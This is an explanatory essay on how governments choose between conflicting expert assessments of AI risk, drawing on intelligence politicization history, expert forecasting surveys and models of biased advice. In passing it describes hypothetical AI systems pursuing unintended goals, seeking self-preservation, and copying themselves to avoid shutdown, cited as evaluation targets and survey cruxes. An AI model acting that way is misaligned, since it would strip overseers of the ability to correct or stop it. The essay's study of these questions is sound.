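# How governments choose between rival expert assessments of AI risk

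## The choice officials face when experts disagree

Governments that make policy on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depend on expert assessments, which are reasoned judgements, written for decision-makers, of how likely and how serious a danger is. Some AI experts expect a catastrophe, while others expect societies to absorb the technology over decades. Officials must choose which view to act on before anyone can settle the question, and a decision to do nothing also rests on an assessment. The AI task force that the White House announced in October 2026 faces this choice, as American presidents did over Soviet missiles, Vietnam and Iraq. Much of what scholars know about the problem comes from the study of intelligence agencies.

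### What the experts dispute

Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies train these models on very large amounts of text and other data. The trained models can write prose and software, answer scientific questions, and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Developers don't design these abilities one by one, so they learn what a model can do largely by testing it. A model evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves, to provide evidence about its risk. Evaluators may ask a model to break into a mock computer network or check whether it would help a novice work with a dangerous virus.

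Two experts can accept the same result from such tests and draw opposite conclusions from it. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) points out that models perform unevenly from task to task, and that there is often a gap between what they do in a test and what they do reliably in real use.

One disputed danger is misuse, especially for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Experts disagree about how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do. Another is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend and people can no longer stop or correct them. Social harms include fraud, faked images and lost jobs. Some are already well documented, but the effect on employment remains contested.

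The Federation sorts opinion into three camps: those who think AI is mostly hype, those who expect "superintelligence" beyond human control, and those who regard AI as a powerful but normal technology. It then compares their views on cyberattacks. The first camp thinks the worry is overrated. The second expects autonomous attacks soon and wants a revolutionary kind of regulation. The third expects defences to spread over a couple of decades and keep the danger manageable. An official who picks an adviser from one of these camps has therefore largely picked a policy. The Federation suggests asking advisers what evidence would change their minds, and whether they expect it to arrive before it is too late to act.

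### How an assessment reaches an official

Intelligence agencies have the most formal process for handling expert disagreement. In the United States, National Security Council staff pass a White House official's question to the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts who write joint judgements for all the agencies. The analysts draft a memorandum, debate it with colleagues elsewhere and revise it. This normally takes about a month, according to Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, in *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*. The council's best-known product is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agencies' joint written judgement on one question. An agency that disagrees can have its dissent printed in the assessment under its own name.

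Officials can get assessments of AI risk from several sources. Advisory panels, such as the one the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads for the International AI Safety Report, review the published evidence and agree on a text. Government testing bodies run their own evaluations. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests frontier models. AI companies also test their own models and publish some of the results. They have the best access to the systems and the most money at stake. Outside experts, such as professors or investors, may need only an invitation to advise a president in private, where no colleague has to review their advice and nobody has to record objections to it.

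Intelligence officers, testing bodies and expert panels can all lose something by reporting bad news. Analysts are independent if they can reach and report an unwelcome conclusion without losing their post, budget, data or audience. An intelligence officer worries most about losing the post. A testing body needs its budget and needs companies to hand over their models. A panel can keep its members and funds even if no one in government reads its reports.

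### Five ways to choose

Officials who dislike or doubt an assessment can simply overrule it. They can also change which assessments reach them, or how much weight each one carries, in at least five ways:

- Commission a second assessment, meaning a rival assessment of the same question from a different group of experts. In 1976 the US government had a group of outsiders known as Team B re-examine Soviet strategic forces.
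- Pick the panel's members. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Scientific Integrity in Policymaking* (2004), accused George W. Bush's administration of skewing scientific appointments.
- Promote an outside expert. In 2020 President Trump brought Scott Atlas, a radiologist who opposed broad lockdowns, into the White House as an adviser on the pandemic.
- Remove or silence an analyst. In May 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, dismissed the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council after a dispute over a Venezuelan gang.
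- Change the standard of proof. Pillar, in *The Perils of Politicization* (2010), describes intelligence managers who ask harder questions of a draft when they expect it to annoy policymakers.

Choosing panel members and promoting outsiders can both amount to selective amplification, which means giving some experts access, office or publicity because of what they conclude. None of the five is improper in itself. A second team may catch a real mistake, someone has to choose the panel, and bad analysts should sometimes lose their jobs. Acting on weaker evidence than usual can also be sensible if the possible harm is large enough. World Politics Review's *The Recent Past and Future of Intelligence Politicization* quotes the intelligence scholar Michael Handel, who wrote in 1987 that a leader may listen carefully to advisers and then decide against them, but that this differs from using political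 authority to receive only information that fits what the leader already believes.

### What counts as politicization

Crossing that line is usually called politicization, which means bending an assessment, or its presentation, to suit a policy for reasons other than evidence. The political scientist Joshua Rovner, who wrote *Fixing the Facts*, defines it more briefly as "the manipulation of intelligence to reflect policy preferences" in *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, an interview with his university, SMU. His definition excludes the ordinary daily contact between analysts and officials, without which intelligence would be useless. Pillar, who spent 28 years at the CIA, uses the word more broadly, to include cases where officials leave the analysts' judgement alone but then mislead the public about what it implies.

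Whether an inquiry finds that officials politicised intelligence can depend on how broadly it defines politicisation. Two American inquiries into the intelligence on Iraq's weapons asked whether anyone had pressed analysts to change their judgements. The Arms Control Wonk blog post *Politicizing Intel* objects that this question leaves out officials who promote the reports they like and ignore the rest. An inquiry that asks only about pressure can clear those officials.

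Robert Gates became director of central intelligence after a confirmation fight over charges that he had slanted analysis of the Soviet Union. In a March 1992 speech to CIA analysts, *Guarding Against Politicization*, Gates (1992) said that even the perception of a tainted search for truth should trouble them. According to Tomes (2015), in *On the Politicization of Intelligence*, Gates was concerned about politicization by managers as well as politicians. His concerns included shifts of emphasis during editing, senior officials' questioning in routine review, and limits on the channels analysts had for expressing another view. He asked for fewer layers of review and told analysts to resist simplifying an issue for the sake of consensus. Warner (2019), in *The Use and Abuse of Intelligence in the Public Square*, recounts that Congress amended the National Security Act the same year to require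 analysis "independent of political considerations".

Most people think of direct pressure, in which an official demands a different conclusion and attaches a reward or threat. Lawfare's *The Danger of Politicized Intelligence after a Nuclear Deal* gives an example from 1969, when the Nixon administration wanted the Senate to approve a missile defence system and pressed Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, to exaggerate what a new Soviet missile could do. Many analysts were sceptical, but Helms intervened anyway. Pillar thinks such demands are uncommon, and that they often fail because they are so plainly improper that analysts find them relatively easy to resist.

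Officials who cherry-pick leave the assessment itself unchanged, but publicize the passages that help them and keep quiet about the others. Pillar argues that analysts have no good answer to this, because an agency that corrected the record on its own initiative would look as if it were campaigning against the policy. Rovner's doctoral thesis, *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (2008), puts cherry-picking under a separate heading, "neglect", because officials who do it ignore intelligence rather than alter it.

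Officials can also repeat a question whenever they dislike the answer, which teaches analysts what their superiors want without anyone saying so. Repetition distorts the picture even when every answer is honest. Pillar's example is the Bush administration's repeated requests for links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. The searches produced many reports on one hypothesis, and a reader could mistake their number for evidence, forgetting who had asked for them. Arguing over those links also left analysts less willing to fight over Iraq's weapons programmes, where doubts would have mattered more.

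Shared assumptions that nobody tests are harder to classify. Rovner uses the term "excessive harmony" for cases where analysts will not challenge the beliefs behind a policy and officials will not criticize the analysts' conclusions. Rovner counts this as a different fault from politicization because no one has distorted the analysis. Pillar uses a looser definition and treats common wisdom as a source of politicization, because analysts who contradict it have to meet a heavier burden of proof.

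Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, adds that retaliation affects future assessments. Analysts who see a colleague lose a job or a security clearance over an unwelcome finding censor themselves without being told to. A study by the research organization RAND points to similar self-censorship. According to The Intercept (2024), the study concluded that officials bias assessments mostly by playing down dissent, and agencies mostly by censoring themselves. The study drew on interviews with fewer than a dozen current and former officials, so its conclusion about which practices are most common is only suggestive.

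Rovner argues that leaders politicize intelligence rather than ignore it because, once they have publicly committed to a controversial policy, they need support at home, and an agency with access to secrets is unusually persuasive. Rovner compared pairs of cases from Vietnam, the Soviet arms build-up and the Iraq war, and found that domestic politics explained politicization better than the organization of the agencies or the people involved. The cases are few, but the argument predicts that the risk of politicization is greatest once a government has publicly committed to an answer.

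### Politicization or correction

Pillar compares an intelligence judgement to a sliding lever because analysts usually estimate how likely or how large something is, rather than choosing between yes and no. A slight influence can shift the estimate a little without anyone noticing, including the analysts. Proving that this happened would require knowing what the same people would have written under a government that wanted a different answer. In August 1964 analysts at the National Security Agency had to decide from unclear intercepts whether North Vietnamese boats had attacked American destroyers a second time in the Gulf of Tonkin. The agency's own historian later called it an "analytic coin toss". Without necessarily being ordered to, the analysts chose the answer that suited President Johnson, and later research suggests they were wrong.

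A complaint from the White House may also be justified. From 1965 to 1970 the CIA's economists maintained that North Vietnam was not shipping arms through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville. They held to this despite growing evidence against it until mid-1970, when the officers who had overthrown Cambodia's ruler supplied proof. President Nixon suspected the economists of slanting their reports. He had reasons of his own to distrust the CIA, but the agency's own history of the affair, which Warner cites, supports his suspicion. Its author interviewed surviving participants, some of whom had believed the military wanted to extend the war into Cambodia and were determined not to give it an excuse. An official who overruled the CIA about the port would have been right, even though it would have looked like a politician bullying experts.

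The analysts were also right in a dispute over Vietnam. In 1962 the heads of the intelligence agencies had estimated that the Soviet Union would probably not put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and it did. The mistake weakened the standing of the CIA's director, John McCone, with President Kennedy. A few months later McCone received a pessimistic draft on Vietnam and sent it back with instructions to heed more hopeful officials. The mistake over Cuba was a fair reason to distrust the analysts, and it contributed to his rejection of their draft. They revised it, but events bore out their first version, and McCone apologized to them.

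The Venezuelan dispute of 2025 is a recent case in which both readings have support. The Trump administration wanted to deport members of the gang Tren de Aragua under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, and its case depended on the gang acting for Venezuela's government. The National Intelligence Council concluded in late February that the gang was not doing so. In March Gabbard's acting chief of staff, Joe Kent, told the council to "rethink". CSIS offers an innocent explanation. New interviews with detained migrants had come in, and the FBI found them credible enough to record a dissent. It also argues that asking analysts to look again at an old conclusion is healthy. But in a leaked April email, Kent reportedly wanted rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and the president. Gabbard's office called the news report about the emails fabricated. If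 the email is genuine, the reason it gives is unrelated to the evidence, which is a strong sign that Kent was pressing for a particular answer. Curlee, who passed the original question to the council from inside the White House, also describes what followed as pressure, though he was a participant and is a critic of the administration.

Gabbard's office in turn accused the dismissed chair of politicizing intelligence. Warner regards such accusations as a tactic that politicians of any party can use to win a policy debate. CIA's *Tensions in Analyst Policymaker Relations* acknowledges that analysts struggle to tell sound criticism of their methods from politically motivated complaints. Steinberg, in *The Policymaker's Perspective*, maintains that most officials will accept bad news if it is reliable and timely, but feel that analysts bring them only obstacles.

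### Three questions to put to every case

It helps to ask separately whether the process was fair given what people knew at the time, whether the assessment proved accurate, and whether it changed policy. An assessment can turn out right or wrong whether or not the process was fair.

The first question about conduct is whether analysts were free to follow the evidence, the second is whether officials applied the same standard to welcome and unwelcome drafts, and the third is whether dissent remained in the text. McCone's handling of the Vietnam draft fails the second test. The Cuba estimate is harder to judge. The analysts knew that the opposite conclusion would have been unwelcome to Kennedy, which is a reason for suspicion, but a careful reader of thin evidence could have made the same mistake, so the error alone does not show that anyone distorted the estimate.

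People can easily overestimate how much expert assessments influence policy. President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act within three weeks of receiving the council's unwelcome conclusion, and Nixon sent troops into Cambodia in the spring of 1970 while the CIA's economists still held to their view of the port. Pillar expects assessments to have little influence where leaders have strong preferences. According to Pillar, a slanted assessment does harm by misleading the legislators and voters who rely on it, and by repeating leaders' own opinions to them, which they then take for confirmation.

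Officials often won't be able to tell which assessment of AI risk is accurate when they most want to know. A forecast that a new model can break into a certain kind of network can be tested within weeks, but several years without incident would do little to refute a warning of a 5% chance of losing control of AI within ten years. For assessments like that warning, people can judge little in time beyond whether the process was fair.

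## What surveys and structured debates show about AI experts' disagreement

Experts' numerical estimates of the danger of AI can differ a hundredfold or more. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, estimates a 99% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, which usually means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the chance is effectively zero, according to Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Researchers have surveyed larger groups to see how typical such extreme views are, and have had opponents argue for weeks to see why these views persist.

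### How far apart the experts are

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has run several of these studies. Its 2022 tournament brought together 169 people. Some were specialists in particular dangers, such as AI or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. The tournament ended just before the release of ChatGPT, so its forecasts are now mainly of historical interest.

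In April and May 2023 the institute followed up with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what divides them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how they recruited eleven "concerned" experts and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They found the concerned experts through staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, and through the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. The institute chose these people because they disagreed strongly, so the gap between the two groups doesn't measure how divided AI experts are in general.

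The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has surveyed a larger group about once a month since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025) chose 339 experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult: highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Across the early questions, which were mostly about AI's abilities and spread, 51% of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and 49% from each expert's uncertainty about their own answer. An official who knew which expert to trust would therefore still face about half of the uncertainty.

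Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a different method, a Delphi study, with 272 experts from 37 countries. Participants in a Delphi study answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, dividing 100 points among five levels of harm from negligible to catastrophic. For 18 of the 24 risks, their average probability of catastrophic harm within five years was at least 10% if governments and companies carried on as usual. Five risks remained above 10% if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions.

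| Study | Who answered | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | AI specialists | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| 2022 tournament | Superforecasters | The same | 0.38% (median) |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Concerned experts | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% (median) |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Sceptics | The same | 0.12% (median) |
| Saeri and colleagues | Experts on the risk in question | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
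| LEAP, mid-2026 | Expert panel | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% (median) |
| LEAP, mid-2026 | Expert panel | The same, if progress is rapid | 10% (median) |

The study by Saeri and colleagues looks far more alarming than LEAP, but it defined catastrophe much more broadly. It would count a cyberattack that cost more than $100 billion and killed nobody, while the LEAP question requires more than 800 million deaths within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance by 2050 to a smaller disaster, one that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Officials who compare headline numbers therefore need to check that the numbers describe the same event.

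Saeri and colleagues found that most of their experts expected typical harm to be "substantial", but the experts disagreed most sharply about the probability of a catastrophe. They also disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as AI systems pursuing unintended goals, than about familiar ones like cybercrime.

### Why they disagree

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides disagree because they haven't listened to each other. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned expert 31, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Yet the sceptics' median forecast moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned experts lowered their forecasts, but three of them credited new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public, rather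 than anything the sceptics had said. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found a similar pattern in other fields, where about 34% of the surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that someone had changed their beliefs.

Despite their different forecasts, the groups agreed on some major points. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The concerned group saw a 40% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity at some point in the next thousand years, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. They differed over timing, with the median concerned expert expecting AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045 and the median sceptic in 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be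 to kill everyone, and how well societies would respond.

These disputes stemmed from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned experts started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

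Field found a similar division among 111 AI researchers and engineers. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that people could always turn off a misbehaving system and that experts overstate catastrophic risks. Others saw future AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. But the division was far from clean. Of all respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

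Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety research. About 63% of the sample knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek similar means, such as resources and self-preservation. Not knowing the arguments may make people complacent, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. The survey can't separate these two explanations, and the well-informed sceptics of 2023 show that knowing the arguments doesn't by itself make people worry.

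Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of disagreement in what experts say in public. They used several language models to extract guests' conclusions about AI, and the premises behind them, from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview programme. The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values, and added any unstated premises that a speaker's argument needed. The researchers paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones by other speakers. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions contradicted each other. The researchers then used the models to look for root disagreements in the contradictory pairs, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences.

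Causal claims made up 40% of the root disagreements, forecasts 26%, current facts 19% and values 11%, although current facts made up 39% of the premises. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. But LeCun expects AI's abilities to grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks well-behaved AI systems could contain a dangerous one. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and argues that humanity would get no second chance after a failure.

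Disputes about jobs followed much the same pattern, with almost half of the root disagreements being about forecasts. In the debate over AI companions, values and definitions seemed to matter more, because guests differed over what counts as a real relationship. That sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

A podcast host chose all these speakers, and people may not give their real reasons in public. The models also had to infer 42.5% of the value premises because speakers hadn't stated them. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. The result is more credible because Rosenberg and colleagues, who could question their participants for weeks, also traced the dispute to expectations about the future and about how AI would behave.

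### Which disputes new evidence could settle

Koçak and colleagues argue that forecasters can update their predictions as events unfold and that research can narrow causal disputes, while disputes over values or definitions call for negotiation or clearer language. If so, evidence could in principle resolve most of the disagreement about existential risk, but an official also needs to know how soon it could do so.

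Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. In their report's example of a fairly informative crux, a concerned expert starts with an estimate of 25% and gives some event a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If the event happens, the expert's estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if not, it will rise to 29.7%. The weighted average of the two is still 25%, but the expert's estimate will change either way.

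One of the questions expected to narrow the disagreement most was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would shrink the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by roughly 5%. An official who postpones a decision until 2030, hoping the experts will agree by then, is therefore likely to be disappointed.

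Such tests would still be useful. The sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views where theory had not, and years of progress without such abilities would reassure the concerned group. But beyond these tests the groups mostly wanted different evidence, so research that answers one side's doubts may not sway the other. The concerned experts cared most about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and signs that AI systems were seeking power. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for better questions by interviewing 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who produced 75.

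Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were weak cruxes in 2023. The LEAP forecasts suggest that the speed of progress matters more than those results implied. The median expert's probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high in a scenario where AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030 as in one where it remains a capable assistant. Evidence of rapid progress should therefore raise many experts' estimates, even if the two camps still disagree widely.

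In practice the panel has changed its views slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers given nine months apart about how important AI will be in 2040, on a ten-point scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Events have moved faster. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. AI agents solved one in 2026, as Live Science reported that September in *Why would you ruin your career?*

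### How the choice of average decides the answer

An official who wants a single number from a divided panel has to combine the answers somehow. Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%, and the government has promised to restrict frontier models if the chance exceeds 10%. Three common averages give these results:

- **Mean:** add the five numbers and divide by five, which gives about 15%.
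- **Median:** take the middle answer, 5%.
- **Geometric mean of the odds:** write the answers as odds of 1 to 999, 1 to 99, 1 to 19, 1 to 4 and 1 to 1. Multiply the second numbers together and take the fifth root, which is about 23.7. Odds of 1 to 23.7 convert to a probability of about 4%.

The government restricts the models if its staff use the mean, and leaves them alone if they use either of the others.

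There are arguments for using the mean, the geometric mean or the median. If the official thinks each expert is equally likely to have the right view of the world, the mean is the correct choice under probability theory. The most alarmed expert then has great influence, and here accounts for ten of the mean's fifteen percentage points. The geometric mean is more sensitive to very low answers. If the first expert said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would drop below 2%. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outlying answers are, which limits the effect of exaggeration but can also hide a warning that may be right.

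Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argues that means mislead when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. In the online discussion of the essay, Bates accepted that there was also a reasonable argument for simple means. The 2022 tournament offers limited help in choosing between means and medians. Its median forecasts were considerably more accurate than those of individual participants, but this was on short-term questions, and nobody can run the same check on extinction. Saeri and colleagues report means and LEAP reports medians, which is another reason not to compare their results directly.

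The threshold for action matters as much as the average forecast. If the threshold were 1%, the government would act on any of the three averages. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology we can't be confident of surviving justifies urgent investigation and precautions. One of the sceptics in 2023 agreed that "a 1% risk is a high risk", although the sceptics' median forecast was well below 1%. A low threshold is easier to defend for cheap measures, such as more research, than for a ban that would deprive a country of much of the benefit of AI.

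### Who answers, and who is right

Whoever chooses the experts can also change the result. In the example, replacing the expert who said 1% with a second one who says 20% raises the median from 5% to 20%. The choice could also matter in practice, because Field's survey found large differences between groups of experts. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 on whether people overstate catastrophic risks, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry staff. However, the survey included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship in Cambridge, and only 10% of the people Field emailed took part.

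Saeri and colleagues let experts nominate themselves, and acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their peers. LEAP's organizers reduced this problem by seeking out prominent people. They found little difference between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, but they mostly compared views on how fast AI would advance, so balancing a panel by profession won't necessarily produce a balance of people who fear AI and people who don't.

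The wording of a question can mislead too. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI progress had been rapid. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) at first presented the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress, which isn't the same thing. The institute revised the report after readers pointed out the error.

Surveys can't show which experts are right, but the experts' past accuracy might help. The Forecasting Research Institute has now checked 38 of the 172 questions in its 2022 tournament. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both specialists and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which specialists had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters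 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, including this one, specialists had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%.

Four results about AI are too few to settle which side understands it better. The specialists, who were the more worried group, were further off than the other group on clean energy, where both expected too much progress, and the two groups' overall accuracy was almost identical. More importantly, people who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about existential risk than those who did badly.

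### Whether the probabilities should guide policy

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on such numbers at all. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier ones. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physical laws, and in 1975 engineers tried to calculate the chance of reactor accidents from the failure rates of parts. There are no earlier cases of human extinction by AI, and nobody has a tested model for calculating its probability. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as speculation that looks more solid with a number attached.

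They argue that relying on forecasters with good records doesn't solve the problem, because skill at predicting ordinary events may not carry over to a unique one. The results of the 2022 tournament support this argument. They also object on grounds of legitimacy, because a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and an expert's unexplained 10% estimate is not such a reason.

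Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities are useful even for unique or distant events, as an addition to scenarios and written arguments. Hickman then worked for the forecasting site Metaculus and was one of the researchers behind the 2023 collaboration. Hickman adds that probabilities make experts accountable, since others can track who predicts AI progress well. This works only for forecasts that events will soon test. Numbers can still expose disagreements that words can hide, since two advisers who both call the risk "serious" may mean 1% and 40%.

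Other critics point out that if nobody can estimate the danger reliably, nobody can be confident that it is small enough to ignore. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that governments ignore many conceivable disasters, such as an alien invasion, without calculating their probability. The disagreement is then about whether the arguments and evidence for AI risk are good enough to set it apart from those disasters, and averaging experts' probabilities can't resolve it.

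Narayanan is also one of the researchers behind LEAP. Many of LEAP's forecasts concern measurable events within a few years, so much of the objection does not apply to them. The objection is strongest against a rule like the 10% threshold, where an arbitrary choice of average could decide whether companies may release their models. It matters less for measures that would be worthwhile at any probability the experts name, such as the tests for dangerous abilities that both sides in 2023 said could change their minds.

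## What formal models say about choosing an adviser

Officials more often hear from two advisers who disagree than average a whole panel's forecasts, and they lack the training to settle the argument themselves. Philosophers have asked what evidence a layperson can use in this position. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models that help show what an official can learn from a biased adviser and when a second one is worth consulting.

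### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that could give a layperson reason to trust one expert over another:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well they answer their rival's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what qualified third parties think of them, including through degrees and appointments
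- their interests and biases
- their track records

Laypeople usually can't check the technical claims in an argument, but they can watch how the experts handle objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. On AI risk, officials could use this test to spot an adviser who hasn't followed the debate. It would not have helped them choose between the two camps in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, since each could state the other's case well. But officials do have an advantage on some points. The camps disagreed about how well societies would respond to dangerous AI, and someone who has run a ministry may know more about that than a computer scientist.

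The number of advisers who agree is harder to interpret than it seems. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is seriously dangerous and consults an adviser who correctly identifies 80% of dangerous models and 80% of harmless ones. Of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous, and the adviser would warn about 80 of them. The adviser would also wrongly warn about 180 of the 900 harmless ones. Only 80 of the 260 warnings would be correct, so a warning raises the official's estimate to 31%. A second warning from an equally accurate adviser working independently raises it to 64%.

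Now suppose the other adviser repeats whatever the first one says. Their agreement was certain whether or not the model was dangerous, so the official's belief should stay at 31%. Goldman proves more generally that an extra expert adds evidence only if they are more likely to agree with a colleague who is right than with one who is wrong. A thousand followers who repeat a guru's opinion therefore add no evidence for it, and a small group of independent experts can outweigh a larger group whose members copy their views from someone else.

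The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that laypeople should assume experts are independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman replied that this would be a poor starting assumption, because people in the same field so often influence one another or learn from the same third person. The experts who raised concerns about AI risk in 2023, for example, came largely from the same networks, so they had probably met many of the same arguments. Their agreement is still some evidence that they are right if they tested those arguments before accepting them. To find out, an official can ask each expert how they reached their view and which objections they considered.

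Third parties' opinions and credentials also rest on agreement among experts, so they help little when both sides have them. LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, but disagree sharply about the danger of AI. The award recognized their work on neural networks, and knowledge of neural networks is only part of what an official needs to understand how AI will affect society.

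Information about experts' interests is often easier for a layperson to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to study drugs they already expected to do well, so bias may not explain the whole gap. AI companies have an obvious interest in reassuring governments about their products. But Goldman warns that researchers across a whole field may exaggerate their findings to attract funds, and critics could say this of AI safety researchers. When both sides have something to gain, an official can't tell which to believe from their interests alone.

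Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of which expert to trust. Most people can't predict an eclipse, but anyone in the right place can see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. Track records work for judging forecasts of what AI will be able to do next year, but they work badly for forecasts of catastrophe, as the 2022 tournament showed.

Goldman's conclusion was mixed, and some philosophers are more pessimistic. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* expresses doubt that judging the experts' reliability will dependably give a novice a better-justified opinion.

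### When a biased adviser is worth more than a neutral one

Goldman lists bias as a reason to trust an expert less. But in 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that a rational official may do better with a biased adviser than a neutral one, even if the biased advice is no easier to get.

Suppose the official who gives a 10% chance that a model is dangerous will restrict it only if the chance exceeds 50%. An alarm from the neutral adviser raises the official's belief to only 31%, so the official allows the model whatever the adviser says. Now suppose the official instead consults a sceptic, who sounds the alarm about half of dangerous models and only 2% of harmless ones. Of 1,000 models, the sceptic would raise 50 genuine alarms and 18 false ones. An alarm from the sceptic therefore raises the official's belief to about 74%, and the official restricts the model.

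| Adviser | Belief after an alarm | Official's chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% |
| One neutral adviser | 31% | 10% |
| Two independent neutral advisers | 64% if both sound the alarm | 7.2% |
| One sceptic | 74% | 6.8% |

The sceptic misses half of the dangerous models but still improves the decision, because the official would otherwise have missed all of them. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers 1998) applies Calvert's reasoning to foreign policy. An unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser warns a leader of trouble in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. By the same logic, an official should give more weight to an alarm from LeCun than to one from Yampolskiy, and more weight to reassurance from Yampolskiy than to reassurance from LeCun.

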